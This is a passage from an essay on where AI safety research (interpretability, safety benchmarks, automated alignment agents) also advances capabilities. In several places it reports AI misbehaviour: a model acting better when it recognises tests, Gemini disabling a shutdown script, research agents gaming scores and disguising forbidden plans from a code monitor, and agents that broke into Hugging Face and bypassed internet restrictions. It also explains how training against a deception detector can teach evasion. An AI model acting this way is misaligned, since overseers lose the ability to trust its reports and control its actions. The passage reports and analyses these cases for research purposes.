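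In a follow-up hybrid, the base model wrote the solution, the reasoning model determined when to backtrack, and a steering vector made the base model do so. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This shows that steering can draw out more skill, but it isn't yet a useful way to get a better model, because the steering requires the reasoning model.

### The 2023 debate over publishing

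Concern about H3 was one reason Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* They concluded that the answer generally depends on how much a result helps alignment compared with capabilities. Publishing brings new people into a small field, lets others check the work, and helps researchers get jobs and funding. But it can't be undone, and most machine learning researchers who read a paper will be more interested in improving models than in alignment.

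They recommended matching the audience to the risk. A researcher with a fundamental insight into how networks work might first send it to a few trusted colleagues. Posting on an alignment forum reaches more people, and a conference paper reaches more still, including many who don't care about alignment. They thought it was less risky to publish techniques for detecting things inside a model, and that publishing another example of a known kind of circuit carried very little risk.

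At the time, they knew of only two capabilities papers motivated by interpretability. But they suspected that interpretability's usefulness for capabilities grows in proportion to its usefulness for alignment, in which case the small number of capability gains only showed that it was not yet useful for either. One contributor thought alignment would require researchers to understand language models well enough to write one roughly as good as GPT-2 by hand. He expected that anyone who understood them that well could also build far more capable systems.

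Others thought the worry about publishing interpretability research was overdone. Stephen Casper pointed out that techniques for making networks more interpretable usually make them perform worse, which is a reason to publish them. He also thought that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it. Neel Nanda, who now leads DeepMind's interpretability team, cared more about how researchers gained status than about who could read their papers. He wanted them to gain it by understanding models, and he thought beginners should stop worrying that their first project would be dangerous. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, would have preferred a large community that shared its results only among its members.

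Both sides pointed out that interpretability is a tiny field compared with capabilities research. Supporters of publishing concluded that each new paper speeds up interpretability by a much larger percentage than capabilities, while opponents concluded that most of the people able to use a paper would use it for capabilities. Both can be true, and neither is enough to determine whether publishing is worth it. A commenter on the case study challenged the assumption that capabilities must benefit more because they are easier to improve. The commenter argued that if capabilities are already advancing quickly and alignment is stuck, one more idea might do little for capabilities and a great deal for alignment.

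Another commenter there suggested focusing research on what models value, because this work would be hard to use for anything except alignment. The objection was that targeted work solves problems researchers already know about, but open-ended work may find others. The disagreement recurred in a different form two years later.

### The turn to practical uses

In 2025 Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. His team at DeepMind then announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead work on problems whose solutions should make advanced AI safer, and measure its progress on proxy tasks, its term for tests that can be run on current models. For example, one group gives a model a hidden goal, and another group, which doesn't know the goal, tries to find it.

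The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, with only a few active at a time. The researchers improved the accuracy of the breakdown without learning whether it was useful. When they then tried it on practical tasks, it helped them discover unexpected features, but it mostly didn't produce the more robust classifiers they had predicted.

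Google DeepMind's main example of practical interpretability work comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers derived a direction for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction might have included something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would itself have caused some of the 8%. Google DeepMind thinks this is unlikely but worth checking.

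This is one of the clearest safety uses of interpretability. The steered model exists only for testing, and nobody would want to sell a version that behaves worse. Steering was also simpler than the alternatives, and Nanda (2025) gives this as a reason to try easy methods first in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In another of the team's investigations, reading the chain of thought was enough. Gemini had sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, which looked like resistance, but it had received conflicting instructions. It always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

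Richard Ngo objected that researchers who insist on a practical benefit within ten years will miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Ngo thinks mechanistic interpretability and theoretical work on the nature of agents are the only two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good, and he fears that practical projects could drift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that nearly all progress comes from incremental work and that such work can reduce the risk substantially. They disagree partly about whether alignment needs a scientific breakthrough, and results from proxy tasks are unlikely to settle that question.

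In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues that researchers are still making good progress towards fully understanding networks, including by finding simpler circuits that describe a network's behaviour more faithfully. He thinks understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that when researchers judge interpretability by its scores, whatever work scores well survives, even if nobody understands the model any better.

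That criticism has some force, because Nanda himself said in 2023 that he didn't want a field whose goal was to make a number go up. His team answers that the number must be a proxy for a safety goal, and that researchers should drop a task when it stops being one. Whether the work counts as safety or capabilities research therefore depends heavily on the task. Exposing a hidden goal is hard to confuse with capabilities research, but recovering a reasoning model's performance is a capabilities measure, even though DeepMind's team used it to test an explanation. A company could adopt the same methods with less cautious targets. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* describes the company's aim as moving from powerful but unreliable AI to "intentionally designed systems", which would be both safer and a better product.

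### Training on internal signals

Developers can use the same measurements to change what a model learns. Nanda suggested in 2023 that interpretability-assisted RLHF could easily improve both capabilities and alignment. He wanted researchers to try it, partly to see whether it would break their interpretability tools and make failures harder to notice.

The simplest way to train against a deception detector would be to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the detector finds signs of deception in the model's activations. The model could then increase its reward either by deceiving people less or by representing deception in a way the detector misses, much as a model can learn to leave its plans out of its written reasoning. Hobbhahn and Chan compared this to leaking a test and recommended holding some detection tools back from training, so that developers could still use them to check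 the finished model.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, another project that DeepMind's team supervised, avoids rewarding the model for a clean reading. Training data can contain a misleading cue that developers can't remove, such as hints that the model is in a training environment. The researchers worked on a hard version of this problem, in which every example contained the cue and they couldn't change the data. After several failed attempts, they found they could identify the directions for the unwanted concept and ablate them during fine-tuning, so that the model had to learn the task without using that concept. They used this method to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general.

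A model that avoids learning the wrong lesson from its data is safer, and the researchers demonstrated their method on a safety problem. But misleading cues are also a common problem in machine learning generally. A hospital fine-tuning a model to read scans would want it to rely on the image of the patient and ignore the scanner's label, and the same method might help. DeepMind's team describes the broader aim as directly improving how developers fine-tune models. The published example shows a gain in safety, but a gain in general capabilities has yet to be shown.

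Interpretability can also improve training without supplying a reward. DeepMind's team read transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning and found outbursts of apparent frustration and signs that the model sometimes recognised tests. The team counts reading transcripts as interpretability, although it doesn't involve activations. As with cheating found in a chain of thought, if a badly designed task causes such behaviour, engineers can fix the task, which may make the model better behaved and more capable. The team did not report how much any fix improved the model.

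## Evaluations and benchmarks built for safety

Some safety researchers specialise in testing models, mostly to find out whether they can do something dangerous. They call any organised test of this kind an evaluation, whether a benchmark with automatic scoring or weeks of probing by experts. Some evaluations measure safety properties such as truthfulness, but the disputed ones measure ability, and developers can also use them to make models more capable.

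### Three uses for one test

Suppose a test consists of 100 repair jobs on real software. A safety team could use it as a warning by deciding in advance that a model which completes 50 of them needs stronger safeguards. The team would then have to try hard to elicit the model's best performance, using good prompts, tools and perhaps several tries, because a score of 30 is only reassuring if the model couldn't easily have got 60. The developer could also use the test as a training target, either by keeping whichever version scores highest or by training the model on similar jobs.

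A test's design affects how well it suits safety or capabilities work. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, an evaluation of a dangerous ability must measure how much the model changes what a particular attacker could do. A model might help a novice a great deal but add little to a state programme that already has experts. Few customers would pay for a higher score on such a test. Tests of software repair are different, because the same skill makes a model better able to act on its own and more valuable as a product.

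### SWE-bench Verified

Academic researchers released SWE-bench, a test of software repair, in 2023. Each task comes from a problem that programmers on one of 12 open-source Python projects had already fixed. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code. It succeeds if the edited code passes two sets of hidden tests. One set failed before the programmers' fix and passed afterwards. The other passed both times, and checks that the model's edit hasn't broken anything else.

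OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company's Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, used SWE-bench as one of its measures. OpenAI's risk policy at the time treated the ability to complete software tasks without help as a key part of "Medium" risk from model autonomy. But some of the benchmark's tasks were close to impossible. In one, the description mentioned only that a program ignored a certain setting, while the hidden test required a warning message with exact wording that the model had no way to know. Tasks like this made models look less capable than they were, and underestimating a model is a worse error than overestimating it when the test is meant to warn of risk.

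OpenAI and the benchmark's creators hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a correct solution. A task was removed if any of these ratings was 2 or higher. If each developer wrongly objected to 10% of good tasks, this rule would remove 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI accepted the loss of some good tasks to be more confident in those that remained.

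The developers found vague descriptions in 38.3% of the tasks and unfair tests in 61.1%. Screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. The team chose 500 of these, keeping as many of the hardest as it could. In August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in the new set, SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original benchmark using the same supporting software. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so removing the faulty tasks accounts for some of the gain.

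This was safety research by intent, since the team wanted a more accurate warning. It also gave every developer of coding models a more accurate score, and they quickly adopted it.

### The 2026 audit

Scores on SWE-bench Verified became standard in announcements of new models. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI ran an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's reasoning models, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts.

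They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were hardest for models, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. That is still well above the 5% to 10% estimated earlier by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If nobody could honestly solve those 82 tasks, the highest honest score would be about 84%, not far above what the best models were scoring.

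Some models had solved tasks of this kind anyway, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one task, GPT-5.2 recalled a setting from the project's release notes that the hidden tests required but the task description didn't mention. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they could recite. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, so they had seen those tasks in training.

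The faulty tests lowered scores and the memorised answers raised them, and an outsider can't tell how far the two errors cancel. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark and stopped reporting them. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation.

### Training towards the test

Developers can use a benchmark as a target without memorising its answers, because they can train on new tasks of the same kind. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) showed how cheap it had become to make such tasks. The team, which included several of SWE-bench's creators, had a language model or a simple program put bugs into working software, and kept only the bugs that broke a previously passing test. This gave them about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and some 20 hours of one person's work.

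Yang and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt thousands of the tasks, and fine-tuned a much weaker open model on 5,016 of the successful attempts. The weaker model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%. They had excluded all 12 projects in the benchmark from their training data, so most of that gain was probably real skill at this kind of work.

Later work has gone further in training models on tasks in the SWE-bench style. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), such training raised a model's score from 22.0% to 64.0%. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes using these tasks for reinforcement learning, with the reward based on whether the tests pass. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a flagship commercial model trained with the same methods, scored 75.3%. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists the move from benchmarks to training environments as a major trend in the field.

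In one documented case, Yang and colleagues drew directly on the work of OpenAI's safety team, using the developers' ratings of the 1,699 screened tasks to train a model that estimates how hard a task is. But they found no strong relation between the difficulty of the tasks and their value as training data, so the ratings seem to have contributed very little to the result. The important ingredient was a real codebase with tests that a program can run, which came from the original SWE-bench, an academic project. The Preparedness team mainly supplied a less noisy benchmark. That helps people choose between training methods, and all of these projects used it, but they could have made most of the same choices with a noisier one.

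### The elicitation problem

A model's score depends heavily on the software around it, called a scaffold, which lets it search files, run code and correct its mistakes. OpenAI pointed out that the same model, GPT-4, solved 2.7% of an easier version of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. If a safety team had set a warning threshold at 20%, GPT-4 would have scored below it with the early scaffold and above it with the later one.

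The differences remained large for later models. Yang and colleagues collected results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified that ranged from 33.6% to 53.0%, depending on the scaffold. Evaluators therefore have to guess how good scaffolds will be after a model's release and search for better ones themselves. Someone who steals a model or downloads an open one can also fine-tune it on a few thousand examples, as Yang and colleagues did. Their fine-tuned model scored 40.2%, partly because of skills it learned from Claude. That score would be a poor estimate of what the original model could do, but a reasonable estimate of what someone could achieve by fine-tuning it.

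A scaffold that gets the most out of a model in a test also does so for a customer. Whoever finds it has done useful safety work and improved a product, and publishing it improves everyone's product. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* (defun, 2024) partly transcribes a webinar in which Max Nadeau, speaking for a funder of such tests, admitted that building a benchmark often takes some work on a capable agent. He expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

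Outside evaluators may be too constrained to discover much that developers can use. The forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* recounts a conversation in which someone at an AI laboratory called outside evaluators very slow and said the company was "far better at eliciting capabilities" from its own models. This is a single second-hand remark from an interested party, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) makes it plausible. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, and they often share a connection that limits how many requests they can send. Under those conditions, there is little danger that their work will speed up products, but a reassuring result also has little value. More time and better access would increase both the danger and the value.

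### Who builds the tests and who uses them

Nadeau's funder was Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation that pays for a great deal of AI safety research. In its call for proposals, it argued that almost no existing benchmarks measured progress towards extreme capabilities such as automating AI research. One of the resulting grants, described in Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*, gave $1,045,620 to a project under Karthik Narasimhan, one of SWE-bench's creators. The money came from the foundation's programme on risks from advanced AI.

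defun objected that Narasimhan's stated goal was to build intelligent agents. A second grant, of $547,452, went to Graham Neubig at Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark of office work, and Neubig had co-founded a company that makes a coding agent. The overlap went on after the grants. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a benchmark for software with visual elements, thanks Open Philanthropy for funding. So do Yang and colleagues, whose acknowledgements list the foundation next to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Neither paper identifies the grant, and the people best able to build a realistic test of agents are often the people who build agents. Still, money meant for safety and money meant for profit ended up supporting the same training data.

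Humanity's Last Exam also has both kinds of backer. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, released it in early 2025. It consists of about 2,500 difficult questions by specialists in many academic fields, and its creators wanted to give scientists and policymakers a common reference for how capable AI had become. Developers soon began quoting their scores in product announcements. The exam gives only indirect warning of danger, because a model that can answer an obscure chemistry question can't necessarily carry out a dangerous project.

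METR, a research non-profit, builds tests that are closer to the dangers people worry about. Its task suites consist largely of software and research jobs. METR times skilled people on the same jobs, then estimates how long a job, measured in human working time, a model can complete half the time. It wants governments, other evaluators and the developers' own staff to be able to use these methods, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. The same post describes METR's early work with GPT-4 and Claude as an informal pilot under confidentiality agreements. Nobody had formally promised to take the findings into account before release, and METR had no right to share them with outsiders, so only the developer was certain to learn from them.

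METR's secrecy rules also mostly protect developers. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. The strictest covers unreleased models, which staff discuss only by codename. METR shares its own tasks, methods and software more freely internally, and eventually publishes much of this work. Publishing is sensible because METR wants other people to check and reuse its tests, but it also means that a developer can usually get the methods by waiting.

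### Would developers have built their own?

Open Philanthropy knew about the objection before it launched the programme. Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, expected the benchmarks to bring superhuman AI somewhat closer, but thought the benefits were larger. She asked 47 senior people who worked full time on reducing catastrophic risk from AI for their views, to find out whether others in the field would stop her. In her *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023), 25 of the 30 who replied were positive or leaning that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Their first instincts were less settled, and 11 felt torn.

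Agreement among people in one small field is weak evidence about the size of the effect, and some of the written answers are more useful than the totals. Oliver Habryka thought it depended on how the money was spent, since fine-tuning runs costing under about $1 million seemed fine to him but spending $5 million to train a frontier model on many game environments seemed bad. Jonathan Uesato, who had worked on process supervision at DeepMind, was more confident about tests of specifically dangerous abilities than about tests of general usefulness. Nate Soares had no idea whether the programme was good. He feared that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and he knew of no workable plan for responding to anything they found.

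Critics argue that a benchmark shows developers where to improve, gives them something to compete over, and attracts investors. In the forum discussion *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (Charlie_Guthmann, 2026), the commenter MichaelDickens added in February 2026 that warnings from benchmarks don't work because people with real power ignore them. OpenAI has since put a major training run on hold over cyber risks, so companies do sometimes act on evidence of a dangerous ability, although the break-in at Hugging Face may well have influenced that decision more than any test score.

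Defenders reply that developers would build their own tests if nobody else did. This is easy to believe of the largest companies. OpenAI can easily afford to pay 93 programmers to read bug reports, and a company selling a coding model needs to know whether it can code. The argument is less convincing for smaller developers. Yang and colleagues wrote that a shortage of good training data was holding open models back, and a public benchmark with a published method is a large part of what their developers needed to fix that. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects this sort of defence altogether, arguing that anyone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously needs much better evidence before speeding AI up.

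As with RLHF, defenders also have to ask which benefits would have come without the public benchmark. If a developer would have had an equally good private test within months, it learns little from the public one. But governments, journalists and rival researchers learn nothing from a private test, and without public benchmarks they might have waited years for comparable information or never got it. Publishing therefore adds little to the speed-up, which depends mostly on what developers learn, but it warns people who had no other source. This seems to me the best argument for publishing, though it fails if those people do nothing with the warning.

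Better evidence could settle part of this. One could compare a skill that acquired a popular public benchmark with a similar skill that did not. Suppose models had been improving by 10 points a year on private tests of both. After the benchmark came out, they improved by 16 points a year on the first skill and 14 on the second. The benchmark would then deserve credit for about 2 points a year:

(16 − 10) − (14 − 10) = 2

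The comparison needs the private tests because scores on the public one would also rise through memorisation. Even then it could mislead, since researchers tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve quickly. Company records would be better evidence. If they showed that OpenAI or Anthropic had good internal coding tests before August 2024 and made the same training decisions using them, the defenders would be right about the leading developers. Records of teams choosing their data or methods because of a public score would support the critics.

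### Private tasks and restricted access

Keeping the test tasks secret is the usual remedy for memorisation. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks, password protection and canary strings, which are unusual strings of text that developers can search for to remove a benchmark from their training data. The evaluation of SWE-bench Multimodal's main test set is private, so developers have to submit their answers for scoring, according to OpenLM's *SWE-bench* page.

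These measures keep a score meaningful, but they do much less to stop people training towards the test. Yang and colleagues' model improved by 33 points without seeing any of the benchmark's projects. Developers only need to know what kind of task to expect. When they know which project it will come from they can do better still. After extra training on SymPy, a mathematics library in the benchmark, the same model went from 33.3% to 42.4% on recent SymPy tasks and got only slightly worse elsewhere. (There were just 22 of those tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.)

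To keep a benchmark from advancing capabilities, evaluators would have to keep its format and tools private as well, and perhaps report only whether a model had crossed a threshold. This secrecy has few drawbacks for a test of help with biological weapons, where no honest developer wants a higher score and the questions themselves may be hazardous. It would have more drawbacks for coding tests, because outsiders couldn't check the tasks for faults, which is how they found many of those in SWE-bench. A government that received only a pass or fail would also have to trust the evaluator's elicitation, which is the part most likely to be wrong.

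## AI systems that automate both kinds of research

People did most of the research in the cases so far, even when they were building AI tools to help them. AI agents can now do some research themselves, and the same agent can work on both safety and capabilities problems.

OpenAI built its 2022 alignment strategy around training AI systems to be better than people at alignment research, then using them to align their successors. It hoped that fairly narrow systems would be enough and would be easier to align than general ones. In 2023 it pledged computing power to alignment for the same purpose.

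The main objection was that an assistant good enough to do useful alignment research could probably do useful capabilities research too. A company racing its competitors would have strong reasons to use it for that, and OpenAI had not explained how it would avoid doing so. The plan could also justify more capabilities work, since a slightly stronger assistant would be slightly better at alignment research. One reply is that alignment research is less mature than most machine learning, so an assistant good at finding the right concepts would help it more. That may be true, but the best evidence of what agents can do comes from problems that can be scored automatically, and capabilities researchers have more of those.

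### The agent, the task and the result

The objection to OpenAI's plan is about the agent. One could also classify the agent's task or its result as safety or capabilities work, and the answers can differ. Building a general agent is capabilities research by almost any definition. The same agent can still do a safety task, and a safety task can produce a method that mostly helps capabilities.

Anthropic notes in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that its models already help to develop their successors, and asks whether they could give alignment researchers the same help. Two of its projects from that spring gave agents different kinds of task. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had an agent fine-tune models to reduce problems such as sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe), which is easy to classify as safety work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*,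 Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for better weak-to-strong methods, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. This task is harder to classify because the usual measure of success, PGR, counts any recovered ability.

### Ten alignment failures

The most detailed evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose Anthropic model, tried to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. These were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, power seeking, reward hacking, social bias, privacy violations, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model is processing).

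For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper. Before training began, a monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the small model, and a separate program scored the outcome.

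The researchers scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the model's original score and a perfect one, calculated in the same way as PGR. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. A method that closed 64%, 27% and 8% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 24%, compared with an ordinary average of 33%. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

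According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The improvements mostly held up in Petri, a tool in which one model holds conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour in another, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

### The comparison with people

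Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and followed the same rules as the agents. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPU, while a researcher cost $150.

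This mainly compares testing with not testing. The researchers submitted written ideas and never saw a result, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. The capability check was especially hard to pass without testing. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed it and scored above zero. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' lead, as Chen and colleagues point out.

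Claude's lead over human researchers depends on which human proposals it is compared with. Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

A separate test is more informative about research judgement. The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 from an idea the agents chose, and the two groups did about equally well. For this kind of task, human direction didn't add much once the agents could test their ideas.

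People had already done an important part of the work by choosing and checking the benchmarks. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, their winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The method closed 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and −11.9% on another, where the model got worse.

Much of alignment research has no such benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are vague and hard to supervise. Automated research on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. A company could then be confident that it had aligned its next model when it hadn't. The August experiment isn't evidence against this, because its agents worked on failures that people already knew how to measure. The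 paper's title fits the evidence better than the broader title used on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

### Cheating by the agents

After each run, Chen and colleagues had models read the full record of the agents' work, including their reasoning, to look for cheating. They found it in 39 of 1,601 records, or 2.4%. In 26, the agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. In ten it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some records involved more than one kind of cheating. The researchers excluded all 39. Only one had reached the top three for its failure, after a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

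The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitoring models detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of it, because Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal attempts to cheat.

Cheating also matters for classification, because a safety task that ends in a faked score uses computing power without making anything safer. A company that classifies tasks by purpose would still count all of that computing power as safety work.

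### Would a product team use the winning methods?

A company selling a chatbot would want some of these fixes for commercial reasons, because customers don't want invented facts or an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in an email. There is less commercial demand for a model that doesn't seek power in a text adventure.

The winning method for deception trains the model to give the same answer under pressure as to a plain question. It uses pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted claim is true, so the model learns to correct false claims without contradicting true ones. A product team could use this to make answers more accurate. The winning method for sycophancy steers a copy of the model away from flattery and trains the original to imitate the copy. The same technique might teach a model any behaviour that steering can produce.

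However, the general techniques were mostly familiar. More than half of the proposed methods used supervised fine-tuning, and 63% included a way to keep the model from losing its other skills, such as a penalty for drift or a share of ordinary training examples. Both practices are standard in post-training. The agents tended to combine and tune published methods, so a capabilities team could have found most of the techniques in the same literature.

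The resulting models scored lower on following instructions for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The model trained against reward hacking also scored 10 points lower on arithmetic. These methods passed the capability check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Judged by their effect on the trained models, most of the results look like safety work with an alignment tax. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the same methods would raise general capabilities if the agents aimed for that.

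In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week improving a model with 32 billion parameters on ten safety measures at once. Their highest-scoring version got 48.0, but the researchers disqualified it under their rules against useless models because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed scored 21.6. A product team would also have wanted the rule on refusals, which removed more than half of the measured safety gain.

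Automating alignment training could also help a company release its models sooner. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, using around 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's full alignment training of the released model closed 72%. Full training must address many problems outside those ten, so this doesn't show that 60 hours could replace it. But if automation shortens the process, it reduces what Leike called the time-to-deployment tax, and the company can release more capable models faster without doing any capabilities research.

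### The effort of building the researcher

The set-up around the agents may be more useful for capabilities research than any of the methods they found. A team could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of mathematics or coding and keep the survey, shared results, monitor and scoring program. A benchmark called PostTrainBench already tests whether agents can automate ordinary post-training. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their set-up, the agents seemed to do worse without shared results or the survey. These findings came from single runs, but they would also be useful to a team automating capabilities research. Anthropic has published the code so that others can align their own models, but it cannot limit the code to that use.

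Developing such a system could count as safety work because of its purpose, or be divided between safety and capabilities according to how people later use it. Suppose a company spends 1,000 GPU-hours on development, then 3,000 on safety tasks and 6,000 on capabilities tasks. The safety share is 40% if development counts as safety, 33% if the company divides it in proportion to later use, and 30% if it counts as capabilities. Only dividing it by use would show that a system built for safety had become mainly a capabilities tool, but the company can't calculate that split until it has used the system for a while.

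### Rules about purpose and rules about systems

A rule based on purpose would restrict capabilities research and let safety research continue, while a rule based on systems would restrict what anyone may do with a model above some level of ability, whatever their purpose. OpenAI used both kinds of rule in 2026.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could, for example, execute code. That pause depended on what the systems could do, whereas the one it announced in August depended partly on their purpose. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*, the company said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment". Smaller-scale training and evaluation continued. OpenAI's monitoring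 requirement, like the July pause, depends on what the systems can do. Help Net Security reports that it covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The September pause was the broadest. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions while trying to answer a search question. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The company's statement, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, does not exempt safety work. The only safety work it mentions is confirming that the gap is closed and doing more red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI must do both before the pause ends.

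Under that wording, an automated alignment researcher running on one of the paused models would have had to stop, because it searches the web and runs code. Alignment training of those models would also have had to stop. An agent running on a weaker model could have continued doing safety or capabilities research.

OpenAI had a good reason to ignore purpose. An agent that can reach the internet is equally dangerous whether its task is to fix sycophancy or to improve a search product, and the July agents escaped from a test environment. A rule that applies to systems whatever their purpose is also harder to evade. If safety work were exempt, a company could describe almost any post-training as alignment, and the work on Claude Opus 4.8 shows how hard it would be to disprove that claim. But a long pause of this kind also stops some of the research it is supposed to allow time for. That matters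 less when the pause is meant to close a specific security gap than when it is meant to let alignment research catch up.

### What to record for each task

A purpose-based rule works only if someone can check the purpose of each task. The name of the team or agent won't show that purpose once both kinds of research use the same agents. A company would need to record, before anyone saw the result, what the agent had to improve and which model it was running on. The short papers that Chen and colleagues required come close to such a record. In them, the agents described each method, its data and its training settings in advance, and could not revise the description afterwards.

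The record should also include failed attempts. The agents proposed 1,601 methods. If they trained all of them for the full half hour, they used about 800 GPU-hours, and the ten winning methods account for only five. A total based on published results would miss nearly all of that computing power. Figures such as Anthropic's safety share of its AI-driven research compute, or the metrics Chan and colleagues proposed, depend on this kind of detail.

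Each result needs scores for both capabilities and safety, with enough test questions to detect a change smaller than 11 points in either direction. The company would also have to keep adding to the record, because a method developed to reduce sycophancy may later be used to train a better coding model. The short papers have no section for later use, so a task would keep its safety label however people used the result.

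## Testing whether safety benchmarks measure general capability

Scoring a result for both safety and capability is useful only if the two scores measure different things. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked this for dozens of safety benchmarks. The term means presenting a gain in general capabilities as progress on safety. Companies may do this to improve their image, but the paper also describes more innocent causes. Colleagues may assume that anything a famous safety researcher publishes is about safety, and applicants may describe ordinary research in terms that appeal to safety funders.

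The researchers wanted to replace arguments about labels with measurement. For most areas of safety research, they list plausible arguments for and against treating the work as distinct from capabilities research. For example, resistance to malicious inputs might be like resistance to poison, which has little to do with intelligence, or it might come from the ability to handle unfamiliar cases, which is a large part of intelligence. When they tested robustness benchmarks, they found that scores on some closely tracked capability and scores on others did not.

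### From test scores to a correlation

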